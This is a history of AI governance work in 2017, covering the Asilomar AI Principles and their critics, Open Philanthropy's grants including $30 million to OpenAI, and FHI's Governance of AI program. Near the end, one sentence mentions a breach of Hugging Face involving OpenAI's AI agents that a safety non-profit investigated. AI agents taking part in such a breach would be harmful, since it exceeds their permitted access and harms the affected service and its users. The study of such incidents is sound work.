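# AI governance organizations in 2017: who did the work, who paid for it and what they planned

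## Who worked on AI governance at the start of 2017, and what did they agree on at Asilomar?

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and the study of them. At the start of 2017 a few dozen people, most of them at universities and non-profits, worked on how to govern AI systems far more capable than any that existed. Funders had made sizeable grants for this work in 2015, and they made more in 2017. That year policy teams formed at Oxford and at the research lab OpenAI, and Canada and China announced national AI strategies.

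The people involved usually called their subject AI strategy, meaning research on how politics, institutions and competition would affect advanced AI. It overlaps with AI governance but is different from a national AI strategy. Technical AI safety is computer science research on making AI systems do what their designers intend. Researchers in both fields looked ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

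In a 2017 talk in Boston, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale University, described how competition between developers could make advanced AI less safe. Suppose developers can make an advanced system safe if they have time to test it, much as companies test a drug before they sell it. Safety then depends partly on whether they get that time. A developer who expects a rival to finish first has a reason to skip tests, and better computer science does not remove that reason. Dafoe called this a plausible conjecture. It is the main argument for studying an AI race, in which companies or states compete to build advanced AI first and may neglect safety.

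Interest had grown fast since 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about machines that outperform people at nearly everything. Two institutes did almost all the work on the danger from such machines that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a survey by Sebastian Farquhar. By 2016 he counted more than 50 organizations with some program on it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, contributed to this growth with a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Hundreds of researchers, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, signed the open letter that followed, according to the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015). FLI then opened a grant program that drew nearly 300 applicants, according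 to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

These were the main groups at work on governance and strategy in January 2017:

- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, was the largest. Together with Cambridge it ran the Strategic AI Research Centre, set up in 2015 to work out policies for governments and companies before superhuman AI arrived. The founders' plan is in the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*.
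- Dafoe's Global Politics of AI team at Yale was just forming, and most of its members worked for little or no pay.
- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had worked on AI strategy for longer than most, on a much smaller scale than FHI.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studied threats to human survival, AI among them. Its founders were the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype.
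- The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a separate Cambridge center that grew out of a CSER proposal, had money for ten years but few staff yet. Its planners expected research posts to begin around April 2017, as they wrote in *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI*.
- FLI mostly brought people together. It ran conferences, circulated open letters and passed donors' money on to researchers.
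- The Partnership on AI was an association of technology companies that had begun to admit non-profits. Dafoe called it the site where AI governance was happening at the time.

Farquhar's survey left out people who worked on near-term policy, such as rules for self-driving cars, and he noted that many people were moving into that area from outside. The list above covers only those who were thinking about advanced AI.

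At FLI's next conference, at Asilomar in California, somebody remarked that AI strategy was where AI safety had been two years before. Dafoe said in Boston that the remark had struck many people at the conference as true. By his account, only a handful of people in the world had worked seriously and full-time on AI safety at the time of the Puerto Rico conference. By 2017 the leading AI groups had safety teams, and students were choosing doctorates with the subject in mind. In February 2017 AI Impacts reported that FHI and its joint center were still the only large strategy group, and that strategy budgets had grown by about 20% in 2016 while spending on the whole field doubled, which fits the comparison. The comparison was also hopeful, since it implied that strategy would now grow as safety had. Dafoe expected a good deal of unpublished analysis to come out within a year.

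### How the Asilomar principles were made

The conference, officially called Beneficial AI 2017, ran from 5 to 8 January, after a two-day workshop for researchers who held grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's *2017 Annual Report* puts attendance at 146. That figure looks right, since *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists roughly 155 people, including FLI's own organizers. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical history of the meeting, mistakenly gives "over 1000 participants", perhaps because of a mix-up with the number of AI researchers who later signed the principles. The first afternoon covered economics, the whole second day covered human-level AI and superintelligence, and the last morning covered law, policy and ethics.

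The Future of Life Institute's organizers wanted the meeting to end with a set of principles, and the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they produced one. They collected the many views on how to manage AI from existing reports on its benefits and dangers, then drafted a list based on where those views overlapped. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small breakout groups reviewed the draft, added several principles, improved others, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. The organizers then polled all the attendees on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of attendees supported.

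FLI then put the list online for anyone to sign, though these later signers had no say in the wording. CSER (2017) reported more than 1,500 signers by the end of January. Soon afterwards, the news site Gizmodo counted nearly 2,300, of whom 880 worked in AI or robotics. For the year as a whole, FLI counted 1,273 AI researchers among the signers. The total has since reached 5,720.

### What the principles ask for

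The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides 23 principles into three groups. Five concern the goal, funding and culture of research and its relations with government. Thirteen concern ethics and values, including safety, privacy, legal transparency, shared prosperity and human control. The last five, on "longer-term issues", concern AI that may come to exceed human abilities. Five of the 23 relate most directly to governance.

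Principle 3 is one sentence supporting "constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policymakers. It doesn't specify who should start the exchange or in what forum. Blue and Hogan doubt that harmony is the right aim, since conflict is normal in policymaking and lawmakers need not share the interests of an industry they may have to regulate.

Principle 5, on race avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It doesn't limit how fast a team may work, provided the team keeps to the standards. Suppose two companies each have a powerful system nearly finished and could spend another six months testing it. If only one tests, it loses its lead and the public gets an untested system anyway, so both might prefer that both test. Under principle 5 they should cooperate, but they would have to settle for themselves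 which tests count, how each could check that the other had run them, and what happens if one backs out. The field also had no formal safety standards in 2017, as Gizmodo pointed out, so nobody could say exactly which shortcuts the principle ruled out.

Principle 5 also places the duty on "teams", but executives, investors and governments often set their deadlines. It places no obligation on governments. Dafoe quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, who feared a race in which developers cut corners on safety and thought such a race would be especially hard to prevent among national governments.

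Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended Asilomar and signed the principles, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that researchers needed a cooperative culture before they could cooperate, and that the AI field was badly placed to develop one. Doctors and architects must complete training, hold licenses and follow professional codes, while anyone who can write code can work on AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of FLI's organizers, told Gizmodo that the Partnership on AI might help companies cooperate, because the benefits of taking part might outweigh what a company loses by sharing information.

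Principle 18 is that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision. It does not cover military AI in general or call for a ban. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the principles, complained in the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Dan Weld Interview* that it had no "operational form". Each side in an arms race can claim that it is only making its weapons more accurate while the other side races. FLI did campaign on this principle. Later in 2017 it supported a letter to the United Nations from more than 130 leaders of AI companies, and it helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about cheap killer drones that drew around 60 million views.

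Under principle 19, capability caution, nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI when planning, because experts disagree about them. A government following this principle would not dismiss very powerful AI merely because it seems far off. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defended the principle by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume the worst case and lose little if they turn out to be wrong. Weld agreed with the principle as written but disliked what he took to be the assumption behind it, that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists misusing AI, and he thought talk of superintelligence distracted from both.

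Principle 23, on the common good, is that people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for all humanity, "rather than one state or organization". Lin thought it was perhaps the most ambitious of the 23 principles, and asked whose ethics would prevail where people disagree. Dafoe said that somebody would also have to decide how to test and deploy such a system, under some voting rule, and that the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind were already asking what that rule should be.

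### How much of a consensus was it?

FLI had set out to discover whether the AI community had a shared vision. The vote is weak evidence that it did, partly because FLI chose the voters. Blue and Hogan object that people with a financial stake in AI had a large part in the agenda and the wording, while the wider public had none. They add that leading critics of the industry were missing, and name six. One of them, Meredith Whittaker, did attend, according to Conn's list of the people in the group photograph. The other five are not on that list, so their complaint still holds.

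The 90% rule probably shaped the text too. If all 146 attendees voted, 15 objectors were enough to block a wording. A principle that named a regulator, a deadline or a required test could easily have drawn 15 objections, whereas hardly anyone would have voted against a general call for safety. Weld's response to principle 21, on planning for risks in proportion to their expected impact, was "How could I disagree?" The method also measured support for each principle separately, without ranking them. Weld told the Future of Life Institute that he had been "a little bit torn" about signing, partly because of the wording of many principles and partly because the list did not show which mattered most.

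The 23 Asilomar principles were not binding, and a developer could violate all of them without penalty. In February 1975, about 140 scientists, along with a few lawyers and journalists, had met at the same place to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) describes how that meeting became the model for scientists who want to govern themselves. But the 1975 rules did not stay voluntary for long. Blue and Hogan recount that the US National Institutes of Health turned them into guidelines for research funding the next year. AI had no equivalent funder in 2017. Much of the real progress, Aguirre said, came from companies such as Google, IBM and Facebook. Paul Berg, who organized the 1975 meeting, had warned in 2008 that it would be too late for this kind of self-regulation once corporate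 scientists dominated a field.

Within weeks of the conference, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center wrote *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*. He argued that unless AI developers are open about what their systems are for and how they work, the public has to trust a technological elite to interpret ambiguous principles reasonably.

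The organizers claimed less for the list than some of its critics assume. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they said they hoped for "aspirational goals" and material for "vigorous discussion". Aguirre told Gizmodo that he wanted people to interpret "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, because the important thing was for developers to think about consequences at all. Lin argued that norms can work without law. His example at the time was the United States, which had never joined the treaty against anti-personnel landmines but, he said, followed it for fear of condemnation. But he also told Conn that the world would be "in for a rough ride" if principles were its primary line of defense.

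Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), went further and wrote in its annual report that the principles had "real teeth", referring to their vocabulary. The 2015 letter was vague about keeping AI beneficial, while the 2017 list explicitly mentioned superintelligence, existential risk and AI that improves itself, and leading researchers still signed it. This was a real change in what a mainstream AI researcher could sign, but as Weld's case shows, the signers did not necessarily share the worry about these risks.

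### From principles to binding law

The principles remained something of a reference point. When California endorsed them in 2018, FLI's policy lead Jessica Cussins called for new norms against "dangerous race dynamics" (Future of Life Institute, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles*, 2018). In March 2023 FLI cited them in its open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter was still a request to developers, but it was far more specific than principle 5 because it gave a threshold and a duration.

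FLI has since focused more on law. In October 2023 it asked for three US policies in a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice, and Filan (2025), introducing an interview with Aguirre, listed improvements to the European Union's AI Act among the institute's main topics. In the autumn of 2025 FLI published a statement, since signed by more than 106,000 people, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. In 2017 Dafoe had told his Boston audience that stopping AI progress was politically infeasible, and principle 23 had only set conditions on what superintelligence should be for.

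In February 2026, Tegmark made the change of approach explicit in a statement listed by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He wrote that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers should write the most widely supported limits into law. Efforts to limit autonomous weapons have also moved toward binding law. In September 2026, FLI, six governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross and others sponsored a forum in New York, where ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument that November.

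## Who paid for AI governance work in 2017, and why did the largest grant go to OpenAI?

The field represented at Asilomar had very little funding. In his survey for AI Impacts, Farquhar estimated that organizations spent $1.75 million on AI safety in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. He forecast $10.5 million for 2017 but called that a very loose guess. These totals cover strategy, ethics and outreach as well as technical research.

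Strategy got between a fifth and a quarter of the money. Farquhar's budget figures for individual groups add up to about $1.5 million for strategy in 2016 and $2.1 million in 2017. FHI and its joint center with Cambridge account for at least four-fifths of both sums. The strategy figures are probably too high, because he counted almost all of FHI's budget as strategy, and FHI also worked on biosecurity and technical AI safety. In its first-quarter report, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) expected to spend about £1.3 million (roughly $1.6 million) on all its work that year, while Farquhar forecast that FHI and the joint center would spend $1.8 million on strategy alone.

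He reported that strategy budgets grew by 20% in 2016, but his own figures show a rise from about $0.9 million to $1.5 million, or around 60%. He may have left out the small university projects that began spending FLI's grants that year, though FHI and the joint center alone grew by nearly 30%. By any of these figures, strategy grew more slowly than the field as a whole.

The totals depend on several assumptions. Farquhar counted money when an organization spent it, which could be a year or more after a funder announced it. He included only work explicitly meant to reduce the danger from superhuman AI, and if an organization also did other work, he estimated the share that qualified. For companies, he multiplied a rough count of safety researchers by $300,000. His survey excluded near-term policy, so it missed one of the largest sums committed to AI governance in 2017.

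### Open Philanthropy's governance grants

Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of work on governing advanced AI that year. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and it now calls itself Coefficient Giving. In 2017 it made grants to three university groups that worked on governance:

- FHI received £1,620,452 in March, then worth $1,995,425. This was general support, which the recipient may spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that £1 million would go into FHI's reserves and that most of the rest would pay for new junior staff.
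- The UCLA School of Law received $1,536,222 in May. Two of its professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re, planned to hire two fellows for three years to do research, publish papers and hold workshops, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*.
- Yale received two gifts totaling $299,320 for Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI. Open Philanthropy expected them to cover two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, along with Dafoe's salary and moving costs for a period at FHI in Oxford.

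The UCLA gift alone was about as large as Farquhar's count of strategy spending for all of 2016, although UCLA would spend it over three years. Only part of the FHI grant went to governance. Open Philanthropy recorded in a note on a later award that the 2017 money had helped pay for part of FHI's Governance of AI program. FHI relied mostly on academic grants, which arrive irregularly, and had £327,000 in free reserves against annual costs of about £1 million. With more than a year's costs in reserve, it would be able to hire without waiting for a grant decision.

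Open Philanthropy had doubts about FHI. Much of the institute's most important work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding, and FHI had little experience in policy analysis or advocacy. But Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants enlarged an existing program. In 2015 it added $1,186,000 to FLI's grant round, enough for FLI to fund every proposal that the review panel rated among the strongest (GiveWell, *Future of Life Institute grant*). Some of that round went to strategy projects. In May 2016 its staff asked two technologists at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, how it might support policy and strategy work (Coefficient Giving, *Dr. Peter Eckersley, Chief Computer Scientist, and Dr. Jeremy Gillula, Staff Technologist*, 2016). The next month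 it gave the economist Robin Hanson $277,435 over three years to analyze how AI might develop (Open Philanthropy, *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*). That November it gave EFF $199,000 for preliminary work by Eckersley on policy questions (Open Philanthropy, *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts*, 2016).

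Daniel Dewey (2017), who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, admitted of AI strategy in a talk that "we're not really sure how to build this field". For technical safety, he could fund machine learning professors and their students, who already had the right skills. A good strategist needed to know geopolitics, technology policy and enough machine learning to follow developers' forecasts, and Dewey could find no academic discipline that taught all of it. He described the strategy grants as scattered experiments to find out who would be productive. He hoped companies and governments would work out plans for cooperating with each other before they needed them, so that nobody had to invent a strategy in a panic. Farquhar gave a similar explanation for why money for non-technical work lagged.

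### The other funders

Dewey's statement that few other funders had entered the area was true only of work on advanced AI. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation, LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Jim Pallotta launched a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. The announcement, as quoted by the grants directory Granted AI, names Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab as partners and lists media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles as the first areas to be supported. The fund was larger than Farquhar's spending estimates for 2014 to 2017 combined. He mentioned the fund only in passing, as a center whose plans were still unspecified.

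Musk and Open Philanthropy funded the joint Oxford–Cambridge center for strategy research through FLI, and several smaller strategy projects also depended on FLI's grants. Farquhar warned that those grants and some of FHI's academic funding would run out in 2018, possibly all at once. The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that supports research, paid for the new Cambridge center named after it and also funded FHI. FHI had a public grant from the European Research Council as well.

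### Why OpenAI received $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, the San Francisco lab that Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded as a non-profit in 2015. Each annual payment of $10 million was close to Farquhar's forecast for the entire field, and the total was about 16 times the Yale and UCLA grants combined.

Most of the money was general support for a lab that mainly did research to make AI more capable, rather than funding for safety or governance. Farquhar estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, which on his assumptions cost it at most $450,000 a year.

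Open Philanthropy wanted influence in return. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), intensive analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". OpenAI had originally asked only about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

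Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI partly because it expected the lab to have far more influence over events than any organization that worked only on risk, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Transformative AI, its main concern, was its term for AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Dewey put the chance of such AI by 2036 at more than 10%. Open Philanthropy looked for industrial labs that were openly trying to build it, did leading research and employed top researchers. It found two, OpenAI and DeepMind, and thought that a third company, Vicarious, might qualify but published too little for anyone to tell.

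Open Philanthropy also doubted that it could plan ten years ahead. A research grant made in 2017 might address a problem that later turned out not to matter, whereas a close relationship with a leading lab would be useful in many situations. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It usually avoided supplying too much of any organization's budget, but it was comfortable here because OpenAI had other large sources of money.

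OpenAI launched with an emphasis on spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought that labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By March 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer saw a clear disagreement, though it expected that new ones might arise. When asked whether the grant was a bet on openness, Dewey said no. He thought OpenAI treated openness as a good starting point and would not release something it expected to be disastrous.

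### Objections to the grant

In April 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that $30 million was a suspiciously low price for the seat. OpenAI had announced about $1 billion in funding commitments, so the grant was only 3% of its expected money. He reasoned that an organization that rich had little reason to sell a board seat for so little, so it must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was endorsement. He worried that a year later donors would see OpenAI listed among the funder's AI safety grants, notice that other safety groups with the same funder had not criticized OpenAI, and take this for a consensus.

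Commenters on Ben Hoffman's post replied that OpenAI had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted, and hardly needed anyone's endorsement. One pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars was only pledged, so $30 million might be a meaningful sum. Hoffman answered that this would only replace one objection with another, because if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organization that he believed was making AI more dangerous.

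The evidence now favors the commenter. In 2026 a court heard Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its non-profit mission. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk conceded on the witness stand that he had given $38 million. OpenAI had said in 2015 that he was committed to giving as much as $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) put its donations as a non-profit at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. If Open Philanthropy paid its grant in full, it supplied roughly a fifth of all the money OpenAI raised from donors, and nearly as much as Musk did. Ben Hoffman treated the low price as significant, but the price was not actually low. The grant may still have worked as an endorsement, but his fallback objection, that it helped OpenAI grow, is stronger than it looked in 2017. Open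 Philanthropy also looks less justified in having been comfortable with its share of the budget.

Another objection is that Open Philanthropy had personal ties to OpenAI, which it disclosed when it announced the grant. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties could have affected the decision, because Open Philanthropy said that it had identified OpenAI as a leading lab "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and two of those advisors worked there. However, it had also consulted other AI labs and safety organizations, and its judgment of OpenAI's importance turned out to be correct. OpenAI's staff reviewed the announcement before publication, as FHI's and UCLA's staff did for their own grants. Because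 of the disclosure, outsiders could take the ties into account when judging the decision, but they could not tell from it whether a funder without those ties would have made the same one.

Critics today argue most forcefully that the grant sped up AI development and so left less time to make it safe. The trial gave this some support. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman testified that Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million after failing to get his way, which left OpenAI with very little time before its money ran out. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have replaced half of the $20 million a year that Musk had been giving.

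But OpenAI had other possible sources of money. OpenAI (2018) announced several new donors that February, including Jaan Tallinn, and said that Reid Hoffman was giving significantly more. Someone involved in the grant for the funder has since argued that without it, OpenAI would probably have either gone to investors and created its for-profit arm before 2019 or received more from its other backers. He saw essentially no chance that the lab would have failed to start. Donations were in any case tiny compared with later investment, as Microsoft's $13 billion is more than 400 times the size of the grant.

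Years later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about the grant. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad if everything else is equal, but he thought OpenAI probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. The money most likely sped up OpenAI's work a little in the two years before investors arrived. Some defenders of the grant think it also encouraged researchers worried about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI, and that their labor was worth far more to the lab than $30 million. If so, the grant's endorsement of OpenAI, which worried Ben Hoffman, may have sped up AI more than the money did.

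### What came of the partnership

Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant later by whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far OpenAI's leaders and Open Philanthropy agreed about the main risks.

Open Philanthropy's reasoning about OpenAI's future importance was excellent. In 2017 plenty of donors could have given a young non-profit $10 million a year, but very few expected OpenAI to become one of the most important companies in the world. By the spring of 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the end of the trial.

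It is much harder to find out what the board seat changed. Karnofsky told Patel that the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. The person on the funder's side said that Karnofsky had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but added that anyone's influence on a board is difficult to prove. An Open Philanthropy researcher reportedly said that the seat had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. OpenAI built up a policy staff in these years, but no public evidence shows that this depended on Karnofsky. The people who speak favorably of the seat's effects are all on the funder's side or sympathetic to it, and none of them names a decision that his presence changed.

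The best-documented decision of the period was to bring in investors. OpenAI's founders were already discussing a for-profit subsidiary in 2017, the year of the grant. Bloomberg Government reported that they considered giving Musk a majority stake and the right to fill four of its 12 board seats, but the talks collapsed. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. Altman testified that the remaining directors, including Karnofsky, then approved a for-profit subsidiary that could offer shares to investors. This was within about two years of the funder joining the non-profit's board. Altman said that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised about $50 million from charitable donors, but the work would take hundreds of millions and eventually billions. Karnofsky may have improved the terms, or may simply have agreed that the lab needed more money than donors would give.

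Karnofsky left the board in 2021. By then he had married Daniela Amodei, and she and her brother had left OpenAI to found a rival lab, Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had investigated the UCLA grant for Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board the same year.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". That judgment has held up worst. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner and two former OpenAI executives, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, to attack Altman's credibility at that year's trial. The lawyers were choosing testimony that suited Musk, and an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge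 accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. But the court was ruling on those claims, and a funder deciding whether it still trusted OpenAI's leaders on safety would have had to weigh what Toner and the others said.

The same funder now funds outside scrutiny of OpenAI. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face involving OpenAI's AI agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That is $6 million more than OpenAI received in 2017, and more than three times what Farquhar expected the whole field to spend that year.

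## What did the first policy teams at Oxford and OpenAI do?

At the start of 2017, AI strategy was one of four research areas at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and several of the people who worked on it also worked on pandemics or the far future. By the end of the year FHI had a separate program for it, with two directors.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* (2017) describes several projects from that spring. Miles Brundage, a research fellow, wrote a guide to careers in AI policy and strategy for the advice group 80,000 Hours, because the field was growing slowly and needed recruits. He also began a paper on safety agreements that the parties could verify and enforce. Owen Cotton-Barratt led a workshop on what people could do quickly if AI improved much faster than expected. Carrick Flynn studied how AI and encryption might detect crime while limiting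 what the people doing the surveillance could see.

Allan Dafoe then took a year's sabbatical from Yale to work with the group in Oxford, and he and Flynn organized it into a team. The Future of Humanity Institute described the members' work in its third-quarter update. Ben Garfinkel was researching international governance and historical cases. Jade Leung, a new doctoral student in international relations, was starting work on the design of global institutions for AI. Tamay Besiroglu, an intern, was building game-theory models of AI races, and Baobao Zhang, a Yale doctoral student visiting Oxford, had surveyed the public about regulating AI.

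The British parliament heard from FHI early on. The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June, and the committee's *Call for evidence* (2017) asked for written submissions of no more than six pages by 6 September. Dafoe and Brundage wrote FHI's submission. Bostrom also testified in person, alongside the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge, according to the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary on the Lords' report, noted that FHI's written evidence was explicit about long-term safety but that Bostrom did not go into the risks when he appeared. It urged the Lords to accept FHI's offer to help with policy on the subject.

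The Future of Humanity Institute announced the Governance of AI Program, co-directed by Bostrom and Dafoe, in its update for the last quarter. They planned to follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but concentrate on more advanced systems that did not yet exist.

Sources give different founding dates for the program because they count from different events. GovAI, the think tank that grew out of the program, counts from 2016, when Dafoe started his group at Yale. FHI launched the program in late 2017, but its announcement of the launch came out in 2018, the year from which GovAI dates its time as an academic center at Oxford. GovAI left the university in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, with Garfinkel as director.

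### Does a race take away the time needed for safety?

Dafoe's case for treating an AI race as a problem of governance rested on the conjecture that developers can make an advanced system safe only if they have time to test it. By December he was presenting this conjecture as one view among several. Dafoe, in *Governing the AI Revolution*, the slides for a talk at a workshop of the machine learning conference NIPS, quoted someone's opinion that safety is "not a hard problem if we have two years once we have the system" and almost impossible otherwise. He set this beside three other views:

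- Safety is not very hard, or engineers will have to solve it anyway to make AI work.
- Nobody knows how hard it is, and it might add anything from 10% to 1,000% to the cost of development.
- Safety is close to impossible, like building a spacecraft for a moon landing without ever having done a test launch.

If safety is easy, a race does it little harm. If it is nearly impossible, two more years will not be enough, and preventing a last-minute rush would solve only a small part of the problem. The argument is strongest between these extremes, but even there it depends on two other questions Dafoe listed. One is whether teams can do the safety work while they build the system, in which case they need less time at the end. The other is whether anyone can demonstrate that a system is safe. If a dangerous system can pass every test, extra testing time is less useful than the comparison with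 drug trials suggests.

The conjecture also assumes that there will be a finished system to test. Companies have instead released a long series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last. This has given them a lot of practice at testing, but there is no obvious point at which the two years should begin. The conjecture is also only about whether one person who knows what they want can build a machine that pursues it, as Dafoe told a questioner in Boston, and people would still have to agree on what to want.

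Better evidence that competition leads developers to cut corners comes from Brundage, who moved from FHI to OpenAI's policy team in 2018 and left in 2024, according to his website. As he left, he wrote that AI companies cut corners both in preventing biased or invented answers and in guarding against catastrophe, Fortune (2024) reported. He attributed this partly to the difficulty of making believable safety promises and checking whether others keep theirs. Brundage had been working on that problem since the spring of 2017, so he probably arrived at OpenAI expecting to find it, but he still held this view after six years inside a leading lab.

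Another reason Brundage gave was that a company's interests differ from society's. Even a monopolist has a reason to test too little if most of the damage from an accident would fall on other people. A race makes the problem worse, but ending the race would not remove it, and he thought regulation could help.

Many people inside the companies now accept that this is a job for governments. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it begins to move beyond human control, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The petition is good evidence that Dafoe was right about who would have to act, but also evidence that governments had not built the tools nine years later. A day before the petition, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls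 on the chips and techniques that help China. Those controls would hold one competitor back without any agreement between the two sides.

### The research agenda

Dafoe was writing a research agenda during 2017, and in the autumn FHI described it as not yet public. His December slides give its outline, in three parts:

- **The technical landscape** covers how fast and how broadly AI is improving, what goes into making it, how to measure and forecast it, and how much safety costs. One project was a survey of AI researchers, run with FHI's help. Taken together, their answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, and the median respondent put a 5% probability on an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.
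- **AI politics** covers what governments, companies and the public are likely to do. The projects included public opinion, relations between governments and the AI industry, China's AI sector, models of how to slow a race, and the histories of nuclear power, cryptography and the space race. Another was the "deployment problem", which asks what a developer should do if it makes a breakthrough to AGI tomorrow.
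- **AI governance** covers which institutions would be best and how to get them. Dafoe wanted to study how states could verify an agreement on AI, and what they could learn from medical trials, from shared scientific projects such as the physics laboratory CERN, and from the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

Somebody had already begun most of this work. Zhang's surveys and Besiroglu's models belong to the second part, and Garfinkel's and Leung's projects to the third. Dafoe published the full agenda in August 2018 as *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. He kept all three parts but renamed the last one "AI ideal governance" because "AI governance" had become the name for the whole field.

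When someone in Boston asked what a body governing AI should look like, Dafoe said he had no prescription but suggested three conditions. It should have a constitution, meaning an explicit text, based on the common good, that sets out what it is trying to achieve. It should be transparent enough for the people affected to see whether it is building AI according to that text. And it should be accountable, with a peaceful way to replace its leaders if things go badly. He warned that the fairest design might be useless if powerful states or companies refused to join, and that a body many people regard as legitimate, such as the UN General Assembly, is not necessarily effective.

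These are, as he said, ordinary principles of institutional design. The hard part is making them work, as OpenAI's directors found when they tried to remove Altman in 2023.

### OpenAI's policy staff and its Charter

OpenAI's policy work began with Jack Clark, a technology journalist who had worked at Bloomberg. In August 2016 OpenAI announced that it had hired him as strategy and communications director. Policy was one of his four duties, along with strategy, communications and community outreach.

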